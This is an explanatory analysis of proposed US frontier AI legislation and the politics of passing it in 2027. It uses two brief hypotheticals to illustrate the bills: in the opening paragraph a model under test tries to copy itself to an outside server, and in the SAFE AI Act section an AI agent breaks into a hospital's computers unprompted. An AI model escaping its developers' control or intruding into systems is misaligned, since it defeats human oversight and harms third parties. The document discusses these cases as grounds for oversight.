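In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) says her revised bill would also make developers report near misses. For example, if a model under test tried to copy itself to an outside server and a firewall stopped it, the developer would have to tell the government even though nobody was harmed. The bill's weakness is that officials would have no federal standard to measure a developer against, so each order to pause a model could become an argument about whether the company had done enough.

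Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced in a press release carried by Targeted News Service, would turn the administration's informal control over model releases into an ordinary license. Developers would need approval for every advanced model, so the government could stop one without first proving it dangerous.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, as government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it sold them. Testing before internal use matters because a model can cause damage or help build a more powerful successor before any customer sees it. The testing center could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or how much goes into developing them, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that officials could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

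The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a company's AI agent broke into a hospital's computers during a test, the company would be responsible even if no one had told the agent to do it. Breaches of the act's other duties would bring civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy represents Utah, where the White House had helped stop a state AI bill. She said the federal bill would allow Utah to set its own safeguards.

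Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Trump signed it on April 1, 2027, the testing and safety standards would start in October 2028, a month before the presidential election.

All three would be binding oversight under the four-part test. But any bill Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, expires, so the sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would use their last weeks in control to pass a weaker bill.

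### Forecasts for 2027

The morning after the election, Hashim predicted that in the first few months of 2027 Congress would pass a bill stronger than the July FRONTIER Act. He expected it to set tough safety standards and require testing and approval of the most powerful models. With 56 seats, Democrats would need only four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and after such a defeat Republicans would be more willing to defy Trump. Industry super PACs had also turned out to be less frightening than members of Congress had thought.

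That arithmetic is favorable, but it depends on 56 Democrats voting together. In 2022, disputes among Democrats helped stop both the antitrust bill and the privacy bill. Among Republicans, Hawley and Kennedy have backed AI safety measures, but a senator who wants a shutdown mechanism may not vote for a licensing requirement. The TikTok law shows that Congress can move within weeks when leaders of both parties are convinced. A law in 2027 now looks quite possible, though the first few months seem early for a dispute over who licenses the country's most valuable companies.

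Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, expects Democrats to repeat Congress's mistakes with social media unless they plan better. Lawmakers spent about four years berating Facebook and its competitors and got only a TikTok ban that nobody enforced. He blames this first on the lack of a clear goal, since no one agreed on what "safe" social media would be. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), a summary of his column for the newsletter Platformer, adds that Democrats have no fallback if a filibuster or veto stops them and the industry pushes for preemption again, and that the people who want AI regulated rarely talk to one another. The neighbors who oppose data centers, in over 800 local groups, have little contact with safety super PACs or with parents who blame chatbots for harming their children.

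The first warning fits the new frontier bills less well than it fits AI policy as a whole, because the bills have a fairly clear purpose: to prevent catastrophes. But voters mostly fear for jobs, and many also worry about electricity bills and children. A frontier law could work perfectly without addressing any of those concerns. It might even make them harder to address if voters noticed that Congress had passed "the AI bill" and stopped asking for more, as the thermostat model suggests.

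Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, thinks money is the bigger danger. She says companies are "frantically pivoting" toward Democrats, and she expects the companies to argue, as they have for years, that rules would damage the economy and national security. Hashim is more hopeful and sees the shift as a sign that companies will soften their opposition because they expect a Democratic president after 2028. Both could be right if companies accept a law in principle and then work to weaken its terms.

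One of the two main economic arguments against regulation is that rules protect big companies from competition. Franzen notes that JD Vance made this argument as a senator. An established developer can afford evaluators and lawyers, while a new one might run out of money waiting for approval. Opponents who make this argument find it suspicious that the heads of leading AI companies are asking for regulation. The objection applies more to the MONITOR Act's approval requirement than to the July FRONTIER Act, which covered only companies that spent heavily on AI research. Training a frontier model also costs so much that few small companies could attempt it even if no license were required.

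The second argument is that strict rules would drive AI development abroad, above all to China. Trump wrote in September that strong regulation would send AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Trahan answers that California's frontier law has been in force since January and many of the leading companies are still based there. That is weak evidence, because California's law requires little and companies rarely move in under a year. An 18-month delay to a major model would cost a company far more than publishing a safety framework. None of the three bills is meant to impose such a delay, but a slow regulator could cause one.

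### Signature, veto or neither

Trump can sign or veto a bill that passes both chambers. If he does neither, it becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays, as long as Congress is in session. Doing nothing would let him avoid both defending the industry and endorsing a Democratic law.

Overriding a veto looks very difficult. With 56 Democrats in the Senate, supporters would need 11 Republicans to reach 67 votes. In the House, they would need 290 votes, including at least 29 Republicans if Democrats hold 261 seats. Congress could instead attach the AI bill to something Trump wants, such as the annual defense bill. He vetoed a defense bill in 2020, and Congress overrode him.

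His own record on regulation is mixed. He canceled one AI order in May because it might hurt American companies, then signed a milder one. Two weeks after calling the fear of AI a hoax, he signed an accord that mentions possible legislation. Hashim thinks the defeat could lead him to replace the advisers who opposed regulation, and that the growing importance of AI's risks could persuade him to support it.

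A licensing law might also appeal to Trump because all three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary works for him. The bills' sponsors should worry that the department could approve friendly companies quickly and delay unfriendly ones. The administration could also decline to enforce the law, as it did with TikTok. The bills would limit the damage by letting state attorneys general keep enforcing stricter laws such as Illinois's, and the SAFE AI Act's liability rules could give people harmed by a model a claim that doesn't depend on the commerce secretary.
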